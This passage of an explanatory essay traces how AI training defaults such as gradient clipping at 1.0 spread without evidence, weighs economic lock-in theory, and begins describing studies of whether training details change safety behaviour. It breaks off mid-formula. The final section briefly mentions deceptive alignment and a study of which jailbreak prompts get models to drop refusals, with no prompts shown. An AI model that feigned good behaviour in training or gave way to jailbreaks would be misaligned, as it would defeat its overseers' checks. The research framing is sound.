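# How AI training conventions become fixed without evidence, and what that means for safety

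## What a training recipe contains and how to trace a setting to its source

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by choosing a long list of settings and then running a process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program fits a large body of writing. The complete set of settings is the model's recipe. Most teams start with the recipe of an earlier model and change the parts that interest them, so almost any recipe contains defaults, or conventions, which are settings that a team uses because earlier models used them.

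Some defaults rest on careful tests, but others rest on a single test in another kind of network or on no published test. This matters for safety because the recipe can influence what the finished model does, including whether it refuses harmful requests and answers truthfully. To judge a setting, an auditor has to start by finding out where it came from.

### How a model is made

For *Does the Mixer Matter?*, Kirouane (2026) trained a family of small Greek-English models and published all the training settings, which makes them a convenient example.

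The tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Kirouane's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, and an average English token covers about four characters. The network then uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Kirouane's baseline network has 12 layers and about 114 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

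The loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Kirouane's baseline reached 3.36 nats on English validation text, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 3.5 percent each time, out of 32,000 candidates.

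After each batch of text, the computer calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each parameter were moved slightly on its own. The optimiser turns the gradient into a step. Most language-model developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. Both keep running averages of past gradients and their squares, which they use to give each parameter its own step size. The learning rate scales all the steps. Kirouane's runs took 366,211 steps of 8,192 tokens each, about 3 billion tokens in total.

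Those tokens come from a data pipeline, which collects documents, filters them, removes duplicates and mixes the sources in chosen proportions (here roughly three parts Greek to one part English). All of this is pretraining, which produces a model that continues text. Post-training then teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or solve tasks. Kirouane's small models did not go through post-training.

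A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, that the developer chooses and the model does not learn during training. To find out what a hyperparameter contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they change or remove one part of the recipe and keep the rest fixed. When Kirouane removed the mechanism that encodes each token's position, the loss rose by 0.101 nats in Greek and 0.133 in English. Narrowing another component, a small convolution, changed the loss by at most 0.006 nats.

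Interpreting a change of 0.006 requires knowing how much results vary with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In Kirouane's study, the seed determined the starting weights and the sampling and order of the data. Across three seeds, the differences between comparable designs had standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.016 nats, so the position result can be distinguished from run-to-run noise but the convolution result cannot. The ranking of two network designs reversed in both languages when Kirouane moved from seed 42 to seeds 43 and 44, so a team that ran only seed 42 would have reported the opposite finding. All of these variants used the same AdamW settings, which Kirouane did not tune for each design, and the paper limits its conclusions to that recipe.

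### How settings travel

Settings spread most visibly through published papers. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) quotes the optimiser settings of four well-known models: Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. The last three use the same values for Adam's two main constants. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists seven later papers that adopted the GPT-3 recipe. It reports that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a model of about 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast.

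Teams are less likely to notice the settings they inherit from reference code, since downloading a training script brings every number in it. nanoGPT, a compact public script by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a common starting point. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, built on it and followed the practice of Llama, GPT-NeoX, GPT-J and Pythia for the rest of their training protocol. Inherited settings can change a study's conclusion. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, re-ran a comparison of two optimisers whose settings had come from popular codebases. After they corrected three of those settings, AdamW beat the newer method, which had looked better before.

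Settings also spread through released models. A team that continues training from published weights must keep the tokeniser and the shape of the network, because the weights fit nothing else. Teams that train from scratch often borrow these parts anyway. In *ZClip*, Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025) derived their network from the Llama code in Hugging Face's Transformers library and cut the Llama 3 tokeniser down to its 65,536 most common tokens. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained Llama-like networks with the tokeniser of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and so inherited its rule for splitting text into words.

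The least visible route is a library default, the value the software uses when the user doesn't set one. Orvieto and Gower point out that PyTorch, which most researchers use to write their training code, has default Adam constants that differ from the ones language-model developers usually choose, so leaving out one line changes the recipe. In Hugging Face's training tools, the max_grad_norm field sets the clipping threshold discussed below. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical value as 1.0, which is also the library's default.

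Researchers have complained about this kind of copying for years. Willison (2018) quoted François Chollet, then a computer scientist at Google, saying that people in the field "gravitate around cargo-cult practices" and rely on "folklore and magic spells". In a cargo-cult practice, people copy the outward form of something that worked without knowing which part made it work. Chollet's remark predates GPT-3 and was an opinion about machine learning in general, so it is not evidence about any particular setting today.

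### The tracing procedure

Tracing replaces the general complaint with a record for each setting. It has five steps.

1. List every setting. The best source is the resolved configuration that the software writes out at the start of a run, because it includes the values that libraries filled in.
2. Find the first appearance of the setting, in code as well as in papers.
3. Record what evidence its originators offered: what they compared, in what kind of network, with which optimiser, at what size, and with how many seeds.
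4. Follow the copies forward, and note which users added evidence and which only repeated the value. Ten papers that repeat an untested number add up to no tests.
5. Search for re-tests, and check whether the people who ran them tuned the baseline as carefully as its rival.

The auditor then puts the setting into one of four classes. *Re-tested at current scale* means someone has compared it with alternatives in models of the kind and size now in use, and none did better. *Tested once elsewhere* means the evidence comes from another architecture, optimiser or model size. *Never tested* means the earliest source found gives the value without reporting a test. *Contradicted by later tests* means an alternative did better in a later comparison. These classes describe only the public record. A large laboratory may have thoroughly tested a setting classed as "never tested" and published nothing.

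### A full trace: gradient clipping at 1.0

Gradient clipping limits the size of a gradient before the optimiser uses it. If $g$ is the gradient and $c$ the threshold, the clipped gradient is

$$\tilde g = g\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right),\qquad \lVert g\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

The norm $\lVert g\rVert_2$ is the length of the gradient across all parameters. With $c=1$, a gradient of norm 0.4 passes unchanged, and a gradient of norm 4 has every entry divided by four, which keeps its direction the same. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the operation to a fuse in an electrical circuit and calls it "almost standard" for large language models.

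The usual citation for gradient clipping is *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012), which built on an earlier variant from Mikolov's doctoral thesis. The paper deals with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and apply the same weights at each step. Over a long sequence, the gradient becomes a product of many matrices and can grow exponentially. The paper describes the loss as a valley with one steep wall. An unclipped step at the wall throws the parameters far across the valley, while a shorter, clipped step leaves them nearby, where ordinary training can continue.

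They advised setting the threshold from the average gradient norm over a large number of updates, and added that, for a given task and model size, training was "not very sensitive" to the choice. Their own thresholds were 6 for most of the synthetic tasks, 8 for predicting music and 45 for predicting text, none of which is 1.0. The text threshold applied to a loss summed over 200 steps, and would be about 0.2 if the loss had been averaged, as it was for music. A threshold therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the loss. On the same scale, the paper's music and text thresholds differ by a factor of about 35.

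In the paper's experiments, clipping lowered the test error on next-character prediction from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character and improved the test results on all three music collections. The networks had at most a few hundred hidden units, and the optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

**The number 1.0.** By 2020 the network and the optimiser had both changed. GPT-3 is a transformer, which processes all positions of a passage in parallel, and OpenAI trained it with Adam. In the sentence that Heilman and Mohanty quote, the GPT-3 team wrote "we clip the global norm of the gradient at 1.0", without giving a reason or comparison. The corresponding sentence for BERT, from two years earlier, does not mention clipping, but a paper can omit settings that its code uses. GPT-3 is the earliest of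 the four recipes to state the number, though the number may have originated elsewhere.

Several later papers repeat the GPT-3 paper's gradient clipping threshold of 1.0. Meta's team reported "gradient clipping of 1.0" for Llama 2 in 2023. In 2025, Orvieto and Gower wrote that every language-modelling pipeline includes some form of clipping, and their formula sets the threshold to 1 rather than using a symbol for an adjustable value. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) uses 1.0 on a GPT-2-sized model and justifies it as the value from the GPT-3 paper. Kirouane clips at 1 in November 2026.

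**What the setting does in current runs.** Kirouane logged gradient norms before clipping. After the opening phase of training, between 98.7 and 99.99 percent of steps exceeded the threshold, depending on the run, with typical norms around 3. Clipping that often is not acting as a safeguard against occasional spikes. In *CAST*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a model with 19 billion parameters, where the typical norm was 0.15 and only 10 of 4,500 steps had a norm above 1. Batch size probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues averaged each gradient over about 17 million tokens, some 2,000 times as many as Kirouane, and averaging removes noise that would otherwise increase the norm. The two models also differ in many other ways.

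Near-constant clipping may do little harm under AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Kirouane points out that if clipping multiplies every gradient by nearly the same factor, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and almost cancels. Plain gradient descent has no such division, and clipping has a large effect on it. When Orvieto and Gower trained a 160-million-parameter model that way, clipping at 1 cut its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 53.6 to 37.8. Adam reached 21.9. The 2012 evidence thus comes from the kind of optimiser for which clipping matters most.

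**Re-tests.** Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct one, on a model with 1 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.001 the test loss was 2.90 without clipping, 2.33 with clipping at 1.0, and 2.18 with ZClip, their own method, which sets the threshold from the recent mean and spread of the norm. So clipping at 1.0 was far better than none. The comparison with ZClip depends heavily on the learning rate, as the final training losses show:

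| Learning rate | Clipping at 1.0 | ZClip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |

At the default's best learning rate, 0.0005, the gap is only 0.03. It grows to 0.13 when each method uses its own best rate, because ZClip works at a rate where fixed clipping fails. The unclipped run may also look worse than it would under a more usual recipe, because Kumar and colleagues used PyTorch's higher value for one of Adam's constants. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaGC* that raising this constant can itself trigger sudden jumps in the loss.

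Wang and colleagues object to any fixed global clipping threshold for two reasons. Gradient norms usually shrink during training, so a threshold that suits the start is too loose later. Different parts of the network also spike at different moments, which a single global norm can hide. Their method gives each block of parameters its own threshold, which changes during training. Compared with global clipping, it raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.32, 1.27 and 2.48 points on three models, the last with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens.

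The newest comparison, from October 2026, is less favorable to the alternatives to clipping at 1. Li and colleagues trained their 19-billion-parameter model on 84 billion tokens with each of ten methods. Clipping at 1, the default, ranked seventh by validation loss, 0.022 behind their own method, which ranked first. ZClip's loss was only 0.0025 lower than the default's, and AdaGC's was 0.009 lower. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, and in Kirouane's much smaller models, changing the seed alone moved the loss by 0.004 to 0.017, so the order in the middle of the table may be chance. The comparison included no run without clipping, and the winning method still clips at 1 for its first 40 steps.

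Clipping as a technique belongs under *tested once elsewhere*, because the original evidence comes from recurrent networks. The one direct comparison with unclipped AdamW supports clipping, but at 1 billion parameters, well below the size of today's leading models. The value 1.0 provisionally belongs under *contradicted by later tests*. Adaptive rules beat it in both studies that used that threshold, though by small margins once the learning rate suits the default, and inventors of rival methods ran both studies. Neither study reports a fixed threshold such as 0.3, a value worth trying under the 2012 advice when a run's typical norm is 0.15. Semenov and colleagues, who trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters to compare optimisers, name clipping and the learning rate as the two settings most worth sweeping when a model grows.

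The re-tests measured loss, loss spikes and accuracy on general benchmarks, but not whether the threshold affects refusals, truthfulness or any other safety-relevant behaviour.

With such a record for each setting, an auditor can decide whether a default persists because it is good or because it is hard to change. The auditor then needs a way to measure changes in safety-relevant behaviour against run-to-run noise. With that in place, the auditor re-tests the recipe part by part: optimiser settings such as Adam's constants, the parts of the network, the tokeniser with its GPT-2 splitting rule, data filters such as the word list behind the C4 web-text collection, and the defaults for fine-tuning, reward and grading. The last step is to decide whether to keep or replace each default.

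## Telling lock-in from a good choice

A trace shows where a default came from, but not why it has lasted. Developers may still clip gradients at 1.0 because the value works as well as any other, because changing it would be expensive, or because few have looked into it. Economists have a theory of the second case and have argued since the 1980s about how often it occurs.

Path dependence and lock-in are easy to confuse. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on early events and not only on merit. Lock-in means that an option stays in use because switching takes a lot of money or work, even if a better option exists. A path-dependent outcome can still be good. For example, drivers in a country may keep to the right because of some forgotten chance event and be no worse off for it.

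### The keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why computer keyboards still use the letter order of an 1870s typewriter. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer, had rearranged the keys by trial and error because the metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker, brought the layout close to its final form in 1873.

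QWERTY's early lead was small. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon eliminated the typebars, which had been the reason for the layout. The ten letters on the home row of one competitor, the "Ideal" keyboard, can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and in the following decade the main makers of other machines began to offer it too.

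David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. Three features of the new system then reinforced one another:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and a typist's skill was worth more if many offices had matching machines.
- **Economies of scale.** Every additional QWERTY user made QWERTY cheaper and more convenient for the next one.
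- **Nearly irreversible investment.** Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could rearrange keys at little cost, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out a mathematical model of such races in a 1983 paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Most economists know the model from his 1989 article in the *Economic Journal*. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the 1983 paper, counts 14 rewrites in the six years between the two.

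People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must adopt technology A or technology B for good. Half of them, the R-type, naturally prefer A. The other half, the S-type, prefer B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds to its value. For an S-type, the two options are worth

$$U_S(A)=a_S+s\,n_A,\qquad U_S(B)=b_S+s\,n_B$$

where $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the values on merit alone, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $s$ is what each adopter adds. An S-type therefore gives up B and takes A when

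$$n_A-n_B>\frac{b_S-a_S}{s}$$

Suppose an S-type values A at 8 and B at 10, and each adopter adds 0.5. The threshold is (10 − 8) / 0.5 = 4.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A to an S-type | Value of B to an S-type | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9.5 | 11.5 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Tie |
| 8 | 3 | 12.0 | 11.5 | A |

Once A leads by 5, both types choose it, its lead can only grow, and B gets no more adopters. If R-types are the mirror image of S-types, B wins in the same way when it leads by 5. Between those limits the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability (assuming that a tied adopter follows natural preference). *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model in a journal on social simulation, treats this as a random walk with two absorbing barriers. If A's current lead is $x$, and the race ends at $n_S$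 in A's favour or at $n_R$ in B's, A wins with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{x-n_R}{n_S-n_R}$$

With barriers at 5 and −5, A has a 50 percent chance of winning at the start, 60 percent after one person has adopted it and 80 percent once it leads by 3. The race ends after 25 adopters on average.

The worse option can also win. Suppose R-types prefer A by only 1, so they choose B once B leads by 3, while S-types still prefer B by 2. People would be better off by 0.5 on average if everyone used B rather than A, but A still wins with probability 3/8. Once A has won, small incentives have no effect. When A leads by 100, its popularity is worth 50 to an S-type, who loses 2 on merit by choosing it, so a subsidy for B would have to exceed 48 to change that person's choice.

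Lock-in depends on popularity continuing to add value. If popularity adds nothing to an option's value, or reduces it, the two technologies in Arthur's model share the market equally in the long run, and early accidents stop mattering. Both technologies can also survive if the benefits of popularity level off. An auditor who suspects lock-in should therefore be able to say what other users add to the default's value, and whether they are still adding it.

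Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than the model. People adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, the conditions change, and by then users and equipment have adapted to the old choice. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and Britain's narrow railway gauge. Gradient clipping, which began in recurrent networks, has a similar early history.

### The case against the keyboard story

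In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. They judged QWERTY about as good as any alternative.

David had relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly showed that retraining a typist on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy's report. They got a copy from a Dvorak advocacy group in Vermont, and suspected that the modern writers who cited it had never read it. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular account in Reason, says that fourteen typists in the Navy study spent 83 hours learning Dvorak and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 percent from a starting speed of 29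 words a minute.

The Navy team had measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the measured starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests had by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The Navy also did not report how it had chosen the typists. According to a professor who later tested keyboards for the government, Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

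Later tests were much less favourable to Dvorak. A 1956 study for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster. The ergonomic studies in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. The same paper concludes that in 1873 QWERTY was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem.

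An advantage of 5 percent would save a full-time typist about 23 minutes in an eight-hour day, so the typist would need about 220 working days to recover the 83 hours the Navy's retraining took. A beginner, who has to learn some layout anyway, would gain from the first day if Dvorak machines were available. So even if Dvorak is slightly better, a trained typist can be right to stay with QWERTY.

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) makes this kind of distinction precise. In it, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three degrees of path dependence:

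- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is no worse than the alternatives.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
- **Third-degree:** the result is inferior and remediable, meaning that people have, or once had, a feasible way to recognise and reach something better, after counting all the costs of getting there.

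Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis say that nobody has convincingly documented a case in a market. They argue that such cases should be rare because anyone who knows that a better option exists can profit by promoting it, for example by owning the patent and subsidising the first users. Arthur excludes this from his model by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology.

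Their main example is the videocassette recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape, so they could record for longer. VHS outsold Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax's early lead did not protect it from a rival with an advantage buyers cared about.

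Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments to see how often people stay with an inferior product, and found no instance. In a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they wrote that the danger is "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". But an experimental market can't easily reproduce years of investment in skills or factories, to which David attributed much of the cost of switching.

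### David's reply

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) declined to argue over typing speeds, which he considered irrelevant. He wrote that path dependence can matter where no option is clearly inefficient, and that a claim about how history selects outcomes doesn't depend on one keyboard.

David also objected to where his critics placed the burden of proof. Economic theory gives a reason to expect good results from competition only under certain conditions, and network benefits and learning effects violate them. He argued that once a historian has shown that such effects drove a case, people who say the best option won should have to prove it. He thought it circular to reply that someone would already have profited from correcting a mistake. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what the others are doing, can differ from what would serve all of them.

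The reply also sets out what a historian has to show. At the moment of choice, several distinct paths must have been open, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have drifted back to a common one. People must have made the choice unintentionally, or for reasons other than the consequences that matter now. To claim market failure, the historian must also show that the feedback kept prices from guiding people to the better path.

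David's last point is that an assessment of a flawed system as it stands today leaves out everything people have already put into patching it. They keep patching, and at each step another patch often looks easier than starting over.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about the keyboard, because the ten-day figure came from a badly flawed experiment and David offered no other evidence in its place. David's point about the burden of proof still holds, since it concerns what anyone may assume before the evidence is in. For a training recipe, that assumption should depend on whether other people's use of a default makes it more valuable. If it does, the default's popularity is little evidence of its merit. If it doesn't, and a developer could profit from something better without others adopting it, the default's long survival is modest evidence that it is adequate.

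### Lotteries in machine learning

Machine learning has its own version of the theory. Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker points out that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips. Manufacturers had developed graphics chips largely for video games, but the chips happened to be good at multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does.

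David's three causes all apply here. An algorithm needs chips and code that run it efficiently, chip designers improve the operations that most customers use, and a new chip takes years and a lot of money to develop. A simpler explanation is also possible. So many groups may have chosen transformers because parallel processing makes them fast on real machines, and speed is a merit for anyone paying for a training run.

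A popular default may be locked in or may be a good choice, and two comparisons can help tell which. An auditor can compare the default with its rival after the same number of arithmetic operations, and again after the same time or expense on current hardware. If the rival does better in the first comparison but worse in the second, the difference probably lies in the chips or the code. Better code might then change the result, and one skilled programmer can sometimes test that in weeks. If the rival does worse in both, hardware is unlikely to be the reason.

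Nic Fishman and Leif Hancox-Li apply similar reasoning to a whole field in *Should Attention Be All We Need?* (2022), which examines the spread of transformers from translation to vision and other areas. They warn that converging on one architecture creates path dependence and reduces the variety of methods. As tools and skills build up around transformers, switching takes more work and fewer people explore alternatives, so the field produces less of the evidence that could show whether switching is worthwhile. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how much work switching takes.

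The field's recent history gives some support to the other side, because it shows that a lead in machine learning can be lost, as Betamax's was. Transformers displaced recurrent networks despite their long head start, and some developers have replaced AdamW with a newer optimiser called Muon. But developers could see the gains from both changes in their own training results. A rival whose advantage didn't appear in those results would have had a harder time.

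When several well-known models share the same optimiser constants, their agreement is stronger evidence for those constants if the teams tested them independently. Suppose a team that properly tests two settings picks the better one 70 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, if three teams test independently and agree, the odds that they are right are $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 13 to 1. If one team tests and the other two copy it, the odds are only 0.7 to 0.3, or a little over 2 to 1. Readers can seldom tell from published recipes whether teams tested their settings or copied them.

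A developer can change a clipping threshold or a learning rate without needing anyone else to follow, which isn't true of a keyboard layout. Wen and colleagues improved on GPT-3's learning rate, but the researchers who kept it were not locked in to it in any strong sense, since changing it takes one line of code. They probably kept it because copying a setting is free and testing alternatives costs money.

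This complicates the line between second-degree and third-degree path dependence. AI developers can often test a default on a small scale, by training several small models before the large one, whereas nobody in the videocassette market could have tested in advance how the formats would fare. Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as remediable if someone could have obtained the necessary information. An untested default can therefore be an avoidable mistake even if nobody knew it was inferior, depending on how much the test would have cost.

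The argument from private profit works best for training speed and loss, because a developer that improves them keeps the savings. It is much weaker for safety-relevant behaviour. Suppose a data filter lowers the loss slightly but makes the finished model more likely to give harmful answers. Part of that harm falls on people outside the company, and the developer may never measure it, so competition would favour the filter. This is the gap David describes between what profits one firm and what benefits everyone. A default can therefore pass many careful tests of loss without anyone testing its effect on safety. If most developers use that default, their models may fail in the same ways.

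### Four questions for an auditor

The debate suggests four questions about any default. An auditor can answer most of them using the record from tracing, and the rest with a limited number of test runs.

**Was there an alternative?** The auditor should look for an alternative that people could have used at the time and find out why they didn't use it. The trace of clipping at 1.0 turned up no early alternative. In other cases, the originators rejected an alternative for a reason that no longer applies, such as a shortage of memory on older chips. This is Arthur's case of changed conditions, and a good reason to repeat the comparison.

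**What made copying more valuable?** A default can become more valuable when others use it too. A shared tokeniser lets a team reuse published weights, and a common architecture comes with fast, well-tested code. Even a default that is only a number can have some of this value, because researchers who keep the standard settings can compare their results with earlier papers. *Path Dependence*, an entry on the economic history site EH.net, describes the same effect in railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use it. A company training its own product gains little from comparability, so it has less reason than an academic group to keep a standard number. If the auditor finds no benefit from shared use, lock-in is unlikely, and habit or merit is a better explanation.

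**What would switching cost?** A change is worth making when

$$G>C_{\text{test}}+C_{\text{switch}}$$

where $G$ is the total expected gain over all the runs that will use the new setting, $C_{\text{test}}$ is the cost of finding out whether it works, and $C_{\text{switch}}$ is the cost of converting code, models and staff. For a clipping threshold, $C_{\text{switch}}$ is close to zero. Suppose a developer plans a run costing 10 million dollars and hopes to save 1 percent of it. The gain is 100,000 dollars, which would justify ten test runs at 5,000 dollars each if the saving were certain, but not if its probability were below one half. A tokeniser is different, because the developer may have to repeat pretraining. Following David, the auditor should also list the patches that the team maintains because of the default. A replacement would save their future cost, and that belongs in $G$.

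**Would people starting fresh choose the same default?** To find out, the auditor compares the default with its rival on their own merits, ignoring how many people already use each ($a$ against $b$ in Arthur's notation). The rival must get the same tuning and quality of code as the default, which takes some care because a shared recipe already favours the component it was built around. The auditor then repeats the comparison at today's prices, including all the money and work needed to switch.

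| Rival on equal terms | Rival after switching costs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No better | No better | The default is a good choice |
| Better | No better | Lock-in: staying is reasonable until the next fresh start |
| Better | Better | A remediable error |

Some settings are easier to test on equal terms than others. A threshold of 0.3 needs no development, so running it is a fair test. A new architecture, however, might improve greatly if thousands of engineers worked on it for years, as they have on the transformer. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have overtaken petrol cars with comparable investment. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that nobody can confirm or refute such a claim, because it depends on what people would have learned if that investment had been made. The auditor can therefore establish whether a rival architecture is better now, and perhaps whether it is improving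 faster, but not how good it might have become.

Clipping at 1.0 falls between the first and last rows of the table. Adaptive rules would be easy to adopt, and the record contains no evidence that developers are unable to switch. Whether clipping at 1.0 is lock-in or a good choice therefore depends on whether the adaptive rules' small advantage in the re-tests is real.

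## Measuring whether a default changes safety-relevant behaviour

Developers choose between training recipes mainly by loss and benchmark scores. An untested default is a safety concern only if details of training can make two models with similar scores behave differently outside those tests, for example when a user asks for help with a crime. Otherwise, a careful test of the default's effect on loss would also cover its effect on safety.

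Even where behaviour does change, the default may not be responsible. Behaviour can vary randomly between training runs, and if that explains the change, a developer gains nothing by replacing the default and has to test each finished model instead. A default matters for safety only if changing it shifts behaviour in a consistent direction, and an auditor can detect that shift only if it can be distinguished from the random variation.

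### Why sensitivity could be high or low

Sensitivity to training details is how much a finished model's behaviour changes when small details of its training change. Some writers on AI alignment call this path dependence too, although it has nothing to do with switching costs. This sensitivity affects how likely they think deceptive alignment is, where a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. evhub's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) is about that risk.

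Safety-relevant behaviour could be highly sensitive to a default if the default affects the order in which a network learns things. Suppose a network could learn to refuse harmful requests by recognising either dangerous topics or suspicious wording. If one method develops slightly earlier and handles nearly all the training examples, learning the other would barely reduce the loss, so it may never develop. Two networks that learned different methods could then get the same score on an ordinary test but respond differently to a dangerous request in innocent wording.

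Sensitivity could be low because later training can erase these early differences. Networks sometimes change abruptly late in training, when an efficient mechanism replaces several makeshift ones. If a task has only one very good solution, most runs may reach it whatever they learned first. For example, induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, develop at about the same stage of training in transformers of many sizes.

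High sensitivity would make a safety check halfway through training more likely to hold for the finished model, and an early correction more likely to last. But it could also lead two laboratories with almost the same recipe to get models that behave differently, so a safety test of one model would be weaker evidence about the other. Sensitivity probably varies between training processes and between behaviours, so researchers have to measure it.

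### Underspecification

The best-known early measurements come from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. If $R(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on such data, the candidates are

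$$F^*=\{f : R(f)\le R_{\min}+\varepsilon\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable error and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A developer who looks only at $R$ gets an arbitrary member of $F^*$. This causes trouble when the members behave differently on other kinds of data.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and a network trained on photographs of moles can learn to rely on the ink. Every run on those photographs would tend to make the same mistake. With underspecification, runs on the same data fail in different ways, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for disagreement between runs as well as poor average results.

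In one experiment, researchers pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving 100 models for each task. When the models rated how similar two sentences were, their ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90, so the models were nearly interchangeable by the usual test.

The researchers then tested whether a model treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the model's answers and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, and was only weakly related to accuracy on the task. Some of the differences between models came from the pretraining seed, and fine-tuning did not remove them. The experiment therefore met the condition for one kind of social bias, but it could not test conversation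 or refusals because BERT does not hold conversations or refuse requests.

### The 150-model study

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar experiment on refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The experiment tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same jailbreaks.

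The experiment used models from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on different bodies of text. A data recipe here means only the text and the pipeline that prepares it. For each of 25 data recipes, the experiment included three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Each model then went through the same post-training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, giving 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

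Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and WildGuard, an automatic judge, labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. A model's profile is its share of non-refusals on each prompt. Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the profiles of each pair of models.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of the true rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with an old formula from psychology,

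$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

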